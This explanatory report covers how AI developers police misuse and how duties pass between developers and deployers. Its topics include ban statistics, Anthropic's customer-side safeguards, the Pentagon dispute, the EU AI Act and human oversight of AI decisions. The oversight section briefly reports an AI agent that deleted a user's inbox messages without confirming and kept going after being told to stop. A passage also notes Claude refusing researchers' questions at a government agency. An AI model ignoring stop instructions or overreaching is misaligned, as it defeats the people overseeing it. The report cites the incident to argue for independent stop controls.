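The 11.4 million banned accounts include some banned for breaking Anthropic's terms of service or for signing up from a country it doesn't serve, and one person can open many accounts, so the figure is not a count of dangerous users. The nearly eightfold rise could reflect more abuse, more automated sign-ups, better detection or more customers, and the total alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

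The figures on child safety are more informative because they are broken down by detection method. In the same six months, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American centre that receives reports of child sexual abuse material. Of these, 12,614 came from matching uploads against databases of known images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new material, which matching would have missed.

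Wrongful bans are harder to count. Banned users made 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. That is more than 10% of appeals, up from about 4% in the second half of 2024, when users made 36,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed 1,500 bans (Anthropic, 2025). The system may be making more mistakes, or the people who review appeals may have become more willing to correct them.

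Most banned users never appeal. If all 11.4 million bans were wrong at the rate that appeals succeeded, Anthropic would have wrongly closed about 1.2 million accounts. That estimate is probably too high, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. But the 42,000 bans overturned on appeal are probably an undercount, since some people with a good case will open an account with a competitor instead. The true number could be almost anywhere between the two.

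The figures are even less useful for assessing misuse that Anthropic missed. Staff could read a random sample of conversations that raised no alarm, but in the worked example they would have to read about two million to find one bad conversation that the first classifier let through, and customers would not want them to. A more practical method is to test the system with people who are known to be attacking it. Anthropic pays outsiders to look for weaknesses, and planned to check whether its monitoring detected these testers. This measures how well the system catches the attacks they try, which may not be the ones a criminal would use.

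### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic has to store conversations to look for patterns across them, but many businesses had bought Claude on the condition that it would not store theirs. Under this arrangement, called "zero data retention", Anthropic checked each exchange as it happened and then discarded it. In June 2026 it ended that option for its most capable models and began keeping prompts and responses for 30 days.

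Anthropic admitted that its data retention policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", as Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. However, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, only a small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation, and only in controlled circumstances, such as after an automated flag. Each time they do, they leave a record that they cannot alter.

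For a bank or a law firm, this still meant an outsider reading confidential papers. Help Net Security reported that regulated businesses generally understood the security argument, but letting another company hold their data meant notifying customers and reworking contracts. Some also had to follow rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and their staff with the right training and clearance did not work for Anthropic.

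Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which entered public beta on 23 November 2026, moves the data and the human review to the customer. Suppose a thief uses a bank's access key to plan a cyberattack. The prompts and responses go into the bank's cloud storage, encrypted with the bank's keys. According to Metz, Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, occasionally scans the stored data for about 15 minutes at a time. If it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates an alert called a Safety Case. The bank's security team investigates and might cancel the access key.

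| Question | Standard 30-day retention | EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the conversations? | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer, in its own cloud account |
| What looks for patterns? | Automated systems | Automated systems |
| Who reviews flagged cases? | Approved reviewers, under controlled access | The customer's staff |
| Who responds to the alert? | Anthropic | The customer |

Abdullahi explains in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the Safety Case lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The Safety Case contains no prompts or responses. Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot open the transcripts.

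Accounts differ on how much the customer can see. Abdullahi writes that the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), a Brazilian report based on the product's documentation, says the customer's staff cannot directly read the stored records, which are in a protected format. Both accounts could be true if the staff use the identifiers to find the same conversations in their own logs. A customer that keeps no such logs might receive an alert but have very little to investigate.

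Asking the customer to act makes sense when the customer is the victim. A bank has good reason to stop a thief or a runaway agent, and it knows which of its employees should be testing software for weaknesses, and when. Human review still helps to confirm real misuse and clear false alarms, as Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* notes, but the bank now has to pay people to do it.

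The arrangement is weaker if the customer's own managers are behind the misuse, because they would be reviewing themselves. Anthropic limits EFS to eligible organisations, which should reduce that risk, and its usage policy and real-time safeguards still apply. An attack spread across several companies may also be harder to spot when each keeps its own records. The alerts Anthropic receives could help, depending on how much information they contain.

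Customers who use EFS also give up some features. Anthropic's batch processing service refuses new requests, and its Managed Agents service doesn't run sessions, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Under the same document, Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even for customers with zero data retention. This is hard to reconcile with the company's statement that it keeps no copy once EFS has moved the data to the customer's storage.

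More than 100 customers helped design EFS, including every American bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. These organisations have large security departments, but a smaller company may find it harder to staff an alert queue. The beta is too new to show how quickly anyone responds to alerts.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was testing a similar system, Private Safety Processing, with early customers. The system sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the prompts or responses behind it. Customers can store the data themselves or leave it with OpenAI under keys they control.

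### When an open-weight model runs elsewhere

A bank could avoid this argument by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own computers. Then no outside company would hold its data, but none would be looking for stolen keys either, unless the bank hired one.

Almost every step of enforcement depends on requests passing through a system that the developer or its partner controls. Once someone runs a downloaded copy of the model elsewhere, the developer receives no traffic to classify and has no account to close. It can publish a safer version, but it cannot make anyone replace the old one. For example, Alibaba can monitor customers who run its open-weight models on its cloud, but not someone who runs the same model on a home computer.

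A model whose parameters are published keeps the refusals it learned in training. They are less dependable than on the developer's own service, because anyone with the parameters can train the model further and may weaken the refusals, on purpose or by accident. The developer's best opportunity to prevent serious misuse therefore comes before release, when it can still test the model, remove dangerous material from the training data or decide not to publish the parameters. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but the developer can enforce it only after finding out about a breach.

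A company that hosts an open-weight model can still run its own classifiers and ban its own customers, and some developers publish classifiers for hosts to use. If Penda replaced GPT-4o with an open-weight model on its own servers, it could keep its logs, its coaching and its red alerts, but it would have to do whatever monitoring OpenAI now does itself.

When a fraudster runs a private copy of a model, no hosting company can monitor his use or cut him off. He still has to send his emails through a mail service, persuade people to give up their passwords and move money out of their accounts. Mail providers, banks and the police can intervene at those points, as they did before fraudsters used AI.

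## How duties pass from developer to deployer

A developer can monitor a deployment only through the traffic that reaches the developer's own systems. Anthropic can't check whether a loan officer thought before accepting a score, or whether anyone is standing near a machine that Claude controls. It depends on the deployer to check these things. The developer can explain in its documentation what the deployer should do, or require it by contract. The law can also require it, whatever the two companies have agreed.

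### What a deployer needs to know

Suppose a bank wants a model to help it decide who gets a loan. The bank needs to know what the developer built the model for, how often the model makes mistakes, and whether it makes more of them about some groups than others. The bank also needs to know what data the model needs as input, how staff should interpret the answers, and when the developer might change or withdraw the model.

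Developers put much of this in a card, a document that describes a model or product, its test results and its limitations. Microsoft's 2026 cards cover models, platforms and applications. A model card covers only the model, while a platform card covers the service on which customers build their own products. An application card covers a finished product, so it can include who should use the product and what it can do on their behalf. Copilot Cowork's approval step, for example, is part of the application, and the same model in another company's product might send an email without the user's approval.

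A bank that buys a finished product mostly needs the application card. If it builds its own scoring tool, no application card exists yet, so the bank has to work out what the tool is fit for, starting from the model and platform cards.

Cards are least useful for predicting how a model will perform in a particular place, just as Penda could learn little from exam scores about performance in its own clinics. A developer that has never seen the bank's applicants can't say how many creditworthy ones the model will reject. The bank can find out by testing the model on its own past loans. A general warning that the model can make mistakes doesn't help the bank decide where to look for them.

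A deployer can also ignore a card without breaking any promise, which is one reason developers put their most important conditions in a contract.

### Anthropic's rules for high-risk uses

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who sends inputs to its products, including businesses that reach Claude through a cloud provider and the people who use products built on it. A revised version took effect on 12 November 2026. Anthropic said the changes would clarify its requirements in areas such as health and finance and add controls for physical actions, according to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?*

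The policy bans some uses outright, such as developing weapons or suggesting whom the police should arrest. It sets conditions on "high-risk" uses, such as diagnosing an illness, recommending a particular investment, pricing insurance, ranking job applicants or deciding on a loan. A qualified person must review the model's recommendation before anyone relies on it, must have the authority to change it, and remains responsible for the result. The business must also tell the patient or applicant that it used AI, though it doesn't have to name Claude.

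If a bank used Claude to judge whether people could repay a loan, a trained loan officer would have to review each assessment. The policy waives human review for a few decisions that are wholly in the person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim, but not for loan approvals. That seems right, since a loan someone can't repay may hurt them more than a refusal.

The requirements are weaker in excluding internal summaries or analysis that fall short of the final recommendation. If a bank has Claude summarise each applicant's file and leaves the decision to an officer, the requirements might not apply, but an officer who reads only the summary could turn someone down because of a mistake in it.

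Under the 2025 rules, which Anthropic announced in its *Usage Policy Update*, the high-risk requirements applied only to outputs that reached consumers. The new rules also cover a credit score that only the bank sees, if the bank uses it to decide on a loan.

The rules for physical equipment are new and more exact. They apply when hardware that could hurt someone acts on Claude's output without human approval. If a hospital lets Claude adjust a patient's drug pump, for example, a qualified person must be able to observe the pump and stop it at any time. The pump must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's service. The pump itself, or a separate controller, must enforce the maximum dose so that a mistaken or manipulated model can't exceed it. This last requirement is probably the most valuable, because it works even when nobody is paying attention.

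Anthropic has few ways to check any of this. It can't see whether the loan officer read the assessment or just clicked "approve", and it can't see the pump's controller at all. The person refused a loan is not a party to the contract and usually can't enforce it. The policy therefore mostly records who promised to do what, which is useful after something has gone wrong but offers less protection beforehand.

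### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Most customers accept a developer's usage policy or go elsewhere. Governments have more bargaining power, and Anthropic's policy allows it to agree on different restrictions with some of them if it considers the safeguards adequate. In 2026, the company failed to reach such an agreement with the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War).

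Anthropic and three other American companies signed contracts with the department in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The military used Claude for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. Anthropic restricted that use through its contract and through safeguards built into the model, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). The department wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic asked to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

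On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, and did so formally on 3 March. The designation also affected other companies, since the government could now forbid its contractors to use Claude in their work for the Defense Department.

Anthropic argued on technical grounds that today's models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person, and that using them that way would endanger soldiers and civilians. A developer has good evidence on this because it has tested the model and knows many of the ways it fails. Anthropic's argument about surveillance was political. In *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, Amodei, the company's chief executive, pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans'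 movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could assemble those scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, and he thought the law had not caught up.

The government's main argument was that soldiers answer to the president, not to a supplier. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belonged to the military, "not a tech company", in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made the more practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that uncertainty arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of a tool the military depends on. The department also feared that people could die if Claude refused an instruction during an operation.

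The two sides also disagreed about how much Anthropic was forbidding. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complaining that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. Anthropic's published policy does ban both, but the company says it asked the department for only two exceptions. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Common Dreams. If he was right, the dispute was more about who would have the final say than about anything the military planned to do.

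The courts have not settled that question. In an early ruling, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, the California court said the question was not its to answer. Everyone, including Anthropic, accepted that the department could stop using Claude and find a supplier with looser terms. The court had to decide whether the government broke the law by going further.

In August the same court ruled that the designation was invalid under the statute and was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said in public. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government had barred defence contractors from any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, and described the record justifying this as "slim".

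But the government had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld that designation two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether the department's concern was reasonable. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms. The majority thought this was enough even if Anthropic meant no harm, but the dissenting judge thought the statute required malicious intent.

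Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticizes the ruling. The law firm points out that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment. The court relied on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to send updates, a test that almost any software supplier could fail. Seventeen former national security officials also objected. In a brief described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that developers will be reluctant to build in safeguards if the Pentagon can punish any safeguard it dislikes.

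The designation was still in effect in late November 2026. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive. In the meantime, some contractors may have to report where they use Claude in government work and stop using it there if the department tells them to.

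Anthropic has the better argument on autonomous weapons, because it knows something about the product that the customer may not. It has no such advantage on surveillance, and it would be better for legislators than a company to decide what the government may do with its citizens' data. Still, a company can reasonably decline to sell a service for a purpose it objects to. The government's worry about refusals in the middle of an operation is also reasonable, but it could change supplier. By May the government had agreed terms with xAI, Google and six other companies for its classified systems. The worry is a much weaker justification for a measure that also affects Anthropic's other customers.

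### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act adds duties beyond those in the two companies' contract, mostly for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness. The Act specifies what the provider must tell the deployer and what the deployer must do with that information.

Under Article 13, a high-risk system must come with instructions for use. These must state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm. Where appropriate, they must also report how well the system works for particular groups of people and specify the input data it needs. The instructions also cover maintenance, records of the system's operation, and the human oversight measures required by Article 14. The provider must therefore now disclose most of what the bank wanted to know.

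The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's side. A bank that uses a high-risk system must:

- follow the instructions, and assign oversight to competent people;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, and suspend its use if following the instructions may create a serious risk;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them;
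- tell applicants that it is using the system to make or help make decisions about them.

If a bank complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law, the Act treats it as having met the monitoring duty. The bank then doesn't have to run two monitoring systems, but this works well only if the financial rules lead it to watch for the right problems. For example, a system could predict losses very well and still reject reliable applicants from one neighbourhood.

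Articles 13 and 26 depend heavily on the quality of the provider's instructions, because following vague instructions protects nobody. A provider could also list so many limitations that almost any failure would count as the deployer's misuse. The Act's requirement that instructions be clear as well as complete should discourage this, but regulators will have to decide how many warnings are excessive.

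### A bank that fine-tunes a model

The duties change if the bank builds the system itself, for example by buying access to a general-purpose model, fine-tuning it on ten years of its own loans and using the result to score applicants.

Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for those companies to meet their own duties under the Act, and include details such as the acceptable use policy and the type of data used in training. The developer doesn't have to know or test how the model performs on the bank's applicants. If the model is free and open-source, the developer is exempt from providing the documentation unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A bank that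 downloads an exempt model may therefore not get the documentation.

Fine-tuning probably doesn't make the bank a provider of the general-purpose model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a company becomes a provider when its new training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A bank training a model on its loan records would be very unlikely to come close to that.

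But the bank is almost certainly the provider of the credit-scoring system, because it developed it and put it into service under its own name. The bank is also the deployer, because it uses the system. As provider, it has to manage the risks, check the training data, write the technical documentation and assess whether the system complies with the Act before using it. For credit scoring, the Act lets the provider do this assessment itself. The bank must then write instructions for use, which will go to its own lending department.

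Past loans are a risky source of training data. If the bank's officers used to turn down good applicants from certain districts, the records will contain few successful loans there, and the model may learn to reject applicants from them. The developer never had the records and couldn't have found this problem, so it makes sense for the Act to put the duty on the bank.

If the bank had instead bought a finished credit-scoring product and followed the instructions, it would have remained a deployer and the vendor would have been the provider. Article 25 says when that changes. The bank takes over as provider of a high-risk system if it:

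- puts its own name or trademark on the system;
- modifies the system substantially;
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

A bank could unexpectedly take on the duties of a provider without having trained a model, for example if a branch manager started asking a general office assistant to rank loan applicants.

When the provider role moves, the original provider must cooperate and give the new provider the information it needs, unless the original provider has clearly stated that its system may not be turned into a high-risk one. Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A large bank can probably negotiate a useful agreement, but a small lender may have to accept the developer's standard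 terms.

### Which duties apply now

Most of the bank's duties under the Act are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Document a general-purpose model for companies that build on it (Article 53) | Model developer | Since August 2025 |
| Supply instructions for a credit-scoring system (Article 13) | System provider | 2 December 2027 |
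| Take over the provider's duties after rebranding, modifying or repurposing a system (Article 25) | Whoever made the change | 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring |
| Follow instructions and monitor a credit-scoring system (Article 26) | Deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| Meet the high-risk duties for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as lifts | Provider and deployer | 2 August 2028 |

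For now, the developer has to describe its model to the bank, but the Act doesn't yet require the bank to do much with the description. The bank still has to obey data protection, discrimination and financial services law when it scores applicants. The delay gives companies more time to prepare, but it also leaves applicants without the Act's specific protections for another year or more.

American states have divided the duties in different ways. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models. When they release a new model, they must publish its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. The largest developers must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. An Illinois law that took effect on the same day bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect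 in decisions such as hiring, and requires them to tell workers when they use AI for those decisions. The Illinois law applies to an employer even if another company built the software.

California's law is about catastrophic risks and the Illinois law is about employment, so neither would do much for a rejected loan applicant. The EU Act is unusual in trying to connect what one company discloses with what the next one must do.

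### Who is liable when someone is harmed

A company can have a duty under the AI Act without owing an injured person any money. Compensation depends mostly on older law about negligence, defective products and discrimination, and courts are still deciding how to apply it to AI.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a closely watched American case, Derek Mobley claims that Workday's screening software discriminated against him when he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used it. In 2024 the court refused to dismiss the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, which allowed the case to continue. The court did not find Workday liable, although *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes the company as having been "held liable". Even so, a supplier can no longer assume that only its customers will have to answer for discrimination, particularly if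 it does part of the selecting for them.

The judge's reasoning applied to the company that supplied the screening tool, but it is less clear whether agency law could also cover a company that trained an underlying model. Hilbert considers this the main limit of agency law, because choices made in training often do more to shape what a system does. He proposes that courts trace the human decisions behind an output, from the goal set in training to the way the deployer used the system, and divide liability according to how specific each party's intentions were and how foreseeable the harm was. Under this approach, a bank that fine-tuned a model on biased loan records would bear a large share of the liability, and the original developer would bear a smaller one unless it had known of the weakness and failed to disclose it. Setting the shares is difficult, and Hilbert lists this among the gaps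 that need new rules.

The EU has a clearer rule for some physical harms. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A company that substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer. The hospital patient who receives an overdose from a defective pump could have a claim under this directive. The rejected loan applicant could not, because discrimination and purely financial losses don't count as damage on their own. She would need to bring a claim under discrimination or data protection law, most naturally against the bank.

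### Should developers or deployers carry most of the duties?

Experts on AI risk tend to favour putting more responsibility on developers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and can then change their answers. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to cyberattacks, but rated only those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

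For each risk, the experts scored seven groups from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). Developers of general-purpose models had a median score of 4 or 5 on nearly every risk, and so did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Deployers had moderate to high scores on many risks. Members of the public affected by AI mostly scored 2 or 3, although the experts considered this group and AI users the most vulnerable. One expert compared developers to social media platforms, which the expert thought should take more of the blame for misinformation than the people who share it.

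The study is good evidence of what specialists think, but weaker evidence of how to write a law. The experts gave a single score that combined who is able to address a risk, who ought to, and whose actions contribute to it, though these can be different parties. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. About 79% of the participants were from Europe or North America. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but did not influence the analysis. The bank stands to gain if people conclude that developers should carry most of the responsibility.

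The best reason to make developers responsible is that they can fix a problem once for everybody. If a model gives useful help with a cyberattack, retraining it or adding a classifier protects people across thousands of products. Asking each deployer to solve the problem would be wasteful, and many would fail. Saeri and colleagues point out that for the most severe risks, action by deployers would come too late or be too small. Developers should have legal duties because voluntary effort may not be enough when a company that slows down for safety falls behind its competitors.

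This reasoning is much weaker for the bank's loans, because the developer can't see most of what makes them fair or unfair. If the developer were liable for every unfair refusal, it might forbid customers to use its models for lending, or charge so much that only the largest banks could afford them. The bank chose to use AI for this decision and profits from it. It can compare the scores with what its borrowers later do, and go back to its old method if the new one is worse.

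Reed and colleagues reach a similar position for regulated businesses such as banks. They would keep the business that uses the AI primarily responsible, but also hold companies further up the chain responsible according to what each contributed, knew and could have prevented. They also point out that the law normally holds people responsible for a machine's failure only if they could have foreseen it and didn't take reasonable precautions. A bank can make a good case that it took such precautions if it tested its system by district and by age group, but not if it relied on the developer's card instead.

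It seems best to hold developers responsible for dangers that come with the model wherever it is used, and deployers for the decision to use it on particular people. This is harder when the deployer needed information only the developer had. If a developer knew that its model misread the payslips of self-employed people and left this out of the documentation, a bank using the model might still have found the fault by testing. But it would be unfair to hold the bank fully responsible, and a law that did so would give developers a reason to disclose less.

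## How people are kept in control of decisions

Anthropic's usage policy and the EU AI Act both rely on people, such as a bank's loan officer, to catch an AI system's mistakes. This is a form of human oversight, in which a person can understand, correct, override or stop the system. The protection it gives a loan applicant depends on how many of the system's mistakes the officer notices and how often she is right when she disagrees with it.

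### Four forms of oversight

A bank could ask an officer to approve each of an AI system's decisions before it takes effect. It could instead let the system decide alone while she watches and steps in if something looks wrong, or have her review a sample of last month's decisions. Someone, possibly her manager, also needs the power to shut the system down.

Having a person approve each decision suits loans and drug doses, since a mistake can do serious harm and there is usually time to think. Card payments have to clear in seconds, which leaves no time for approval, so a bank is better off supervising its fraud detection system as it runs. Reviewing a sample of past decisions comes too late to prevent the first mistakes, but it can reveal a pattern that no single case shows, such as a doubling of refusals in one district.

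In this table, "developer" means whoever built the finished system, which may be an application builder rather than the company that trained the model.

| Form of oversight | What the developer builds | What the deployer staffs |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | A pause the system can't skip, with the evidence a reviewer needs and an easy way to refuse | Enough qualified reviewers to give each case proper time |
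| Supervision with power to intervene | A live view of the system's work, alerts, and controls for interrupting it or taking over | Someone on duty whenever the system runs, who knows what normal looks like |
| Review of samples afterwards | Logs of inputs, outputs and any changes people made | Reviewers who didn't make the original decisions, and a manager who acts on their findings |
| Shutdown | A stop that doesn't depend on the model and leaves everything in a safe state | A named person with permission to use it, and staff who can do the work by hand |

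A stop control has to work even when the model fails to follow instructions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop. Her instructions were just more text for the model to interpret, so a separate program that cut off the agent's access to the mailbox would have been more dependable. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, the explanatory part of the AI Act similarly recommends, where appropriate, built-in limits that the system itself can't override.

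Deployers can easily neglect their part in a shutdown, which includes keeping staff who can do the work without the system. A bank that has let its experienced loan officers go can still switch off the scoring system, but applications will then pile up, and a manager who knows this will hesitate to do it.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 of the AI Act covers the provider's side. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out, the provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people in charge must be able to:

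- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to a system's output.

The European Commission says Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A loan officer, for example, needs competence to tell a misread payslip from a real shortfall in income, and training to know which payslips the system tends to misread. She also needs the authority to overrule the system, because otherwise she would have to let through mistakes she had spotted.

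This split is sensible, because the provider can't hire the bank's staff and the bank can't add a stop button to the provider's software. But the Act leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for oversight, and neither article limits how many cases one person may review or sets a share of errors that reviewers have to catch. A bank could give an officer twenty assessments a day or four hundred, and only the general words "effectively" and "necessary support" would count against the larger number.

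### When review makes things worse

Suppose the bank's system makes 2,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 5% of them wrong, which is 100 errors. An officer reviews every decision and catches 30% of the errors, leaving 70. But she also overturns 4% of the 1,900 correct decisions, which adds 76 new errors. Her review therefore raises the total from 100 errors to 146.

To work this out for any system, call the system's error rate *e*, the share of errors the reviewer catches *d*, and the share of correct outputs she wrongly overturns *f*. The error rate after review is:

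*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review helps only if the share of all decisions that the officer rightly corrects, *ed*, is greater than the share the officer wrongly overturns, (1 − *e*)*f*. In the example, these are 1.5% and 3.8%. To break even, the officer would have to catch 76% of the errors or wrongly overturn no more than about 1.6% of the correct decisions.

Human review is harder to justify as the system improves. If the system got 20% of decisions wrong, the same officer would reduce the errors from 400 to 344. If it got only 1% wrong, she would increase them from 20 to about 93, because with so few errors to catch, she would overturn more correct decisions than wrong ones. Most of a classifier's alarms are false when misuse is rare for the same reason.

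The formula counts every error equally, which is sometimes wrong. A nurse's unnecessary query that delays a drug by ten minutes does far less harm than an overdose she lets through. In the bank's case, review would be worthwhile if the errors the officer catches were more than about two and a half times as harmful as the ones she adds.

A second reviewer doesn't necessarily help. If two officers judge independently and either can overturn a decision, together they catch 51% of the errors. They also overturn almost 8% of the correct decisions, and the total rises to 198. The AI Act nevertheless requires two competent people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification, such as a match between a face on a street camera and a watch list, before anyone acts on it. This makes sense if stopping an innocent person is worse than missing a match. EU or national law can waive the rule as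 disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities, which are likely to be among the main users.

The bank might do better by reviewing fewer cases, if it can pick those where the system is most likely to be wrong. Suppose half of the system's 100 errors are among 200 applications that it marks as uncertain. An officer who reviews only those 200 would catch 15 errors and add 6, reducing the total to 91. This assumes that she is as good at hard cases as at easy ones, which may be optimistic.

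### How many errors people catch

Two experiments from 2026 measured how well people check AI agents. The larger one is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, and in its manual mode it asks permission before running commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, and partway through each session one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, although part of that drop could be because hasty testers got through more requests.

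These figures are very low for people who do this work professionally. But the testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check.

Yan's experiment is smaller but measures both how often people allow overreaching actions and how often they block necessary ones. People without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, for example by reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and 5.9% of the necessary ones.

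By the formula, this review was worthwhile because it cut the average number of wrong outcomes per person from 7 to about 3.5. But nearly 40% of the assistant's actions were overreach, far more than people would tolerate in a real product. If fewer than about 9% had been overreach, the same reviewers would have made more mistakes than they prevented. Review might still be worthwhile in that case, since most people would rather approve a calendar entry twice than have an assistant read their private messages.

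The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work or if they had a more favourable view of AI.

Expertise reduces people's tendency to follow wrong AI suggestions but doesn't eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A real product with that many errors would probably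 lose its users' trust sooner.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that shows what reviewers gain as well as what they lose. Correct advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while incorrect advice left people less accurate than they were without any. (The tenfold figure is presumably a ratio of odds, since anyone who is already right more than a tenth of the time can't become ten times as likely to be right.)

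Some of the research probably exaggerates automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of it and four without. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they knew little about and had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing tasks from their own work, and the evidence was much weaker in the other studies of that kind. A loan officer may therefore not behave like an online worker, though the radiologists were also experts reading the sort of image they read every day.

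Reviewers can also trust a system too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who could use a large language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who couldn't, a difference that could have been due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Written cases differ greatly from clinical practice, but the physicians who had the model seem to have missed most of what it could have contributed.

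### Ben Green's criticism of oversight policies

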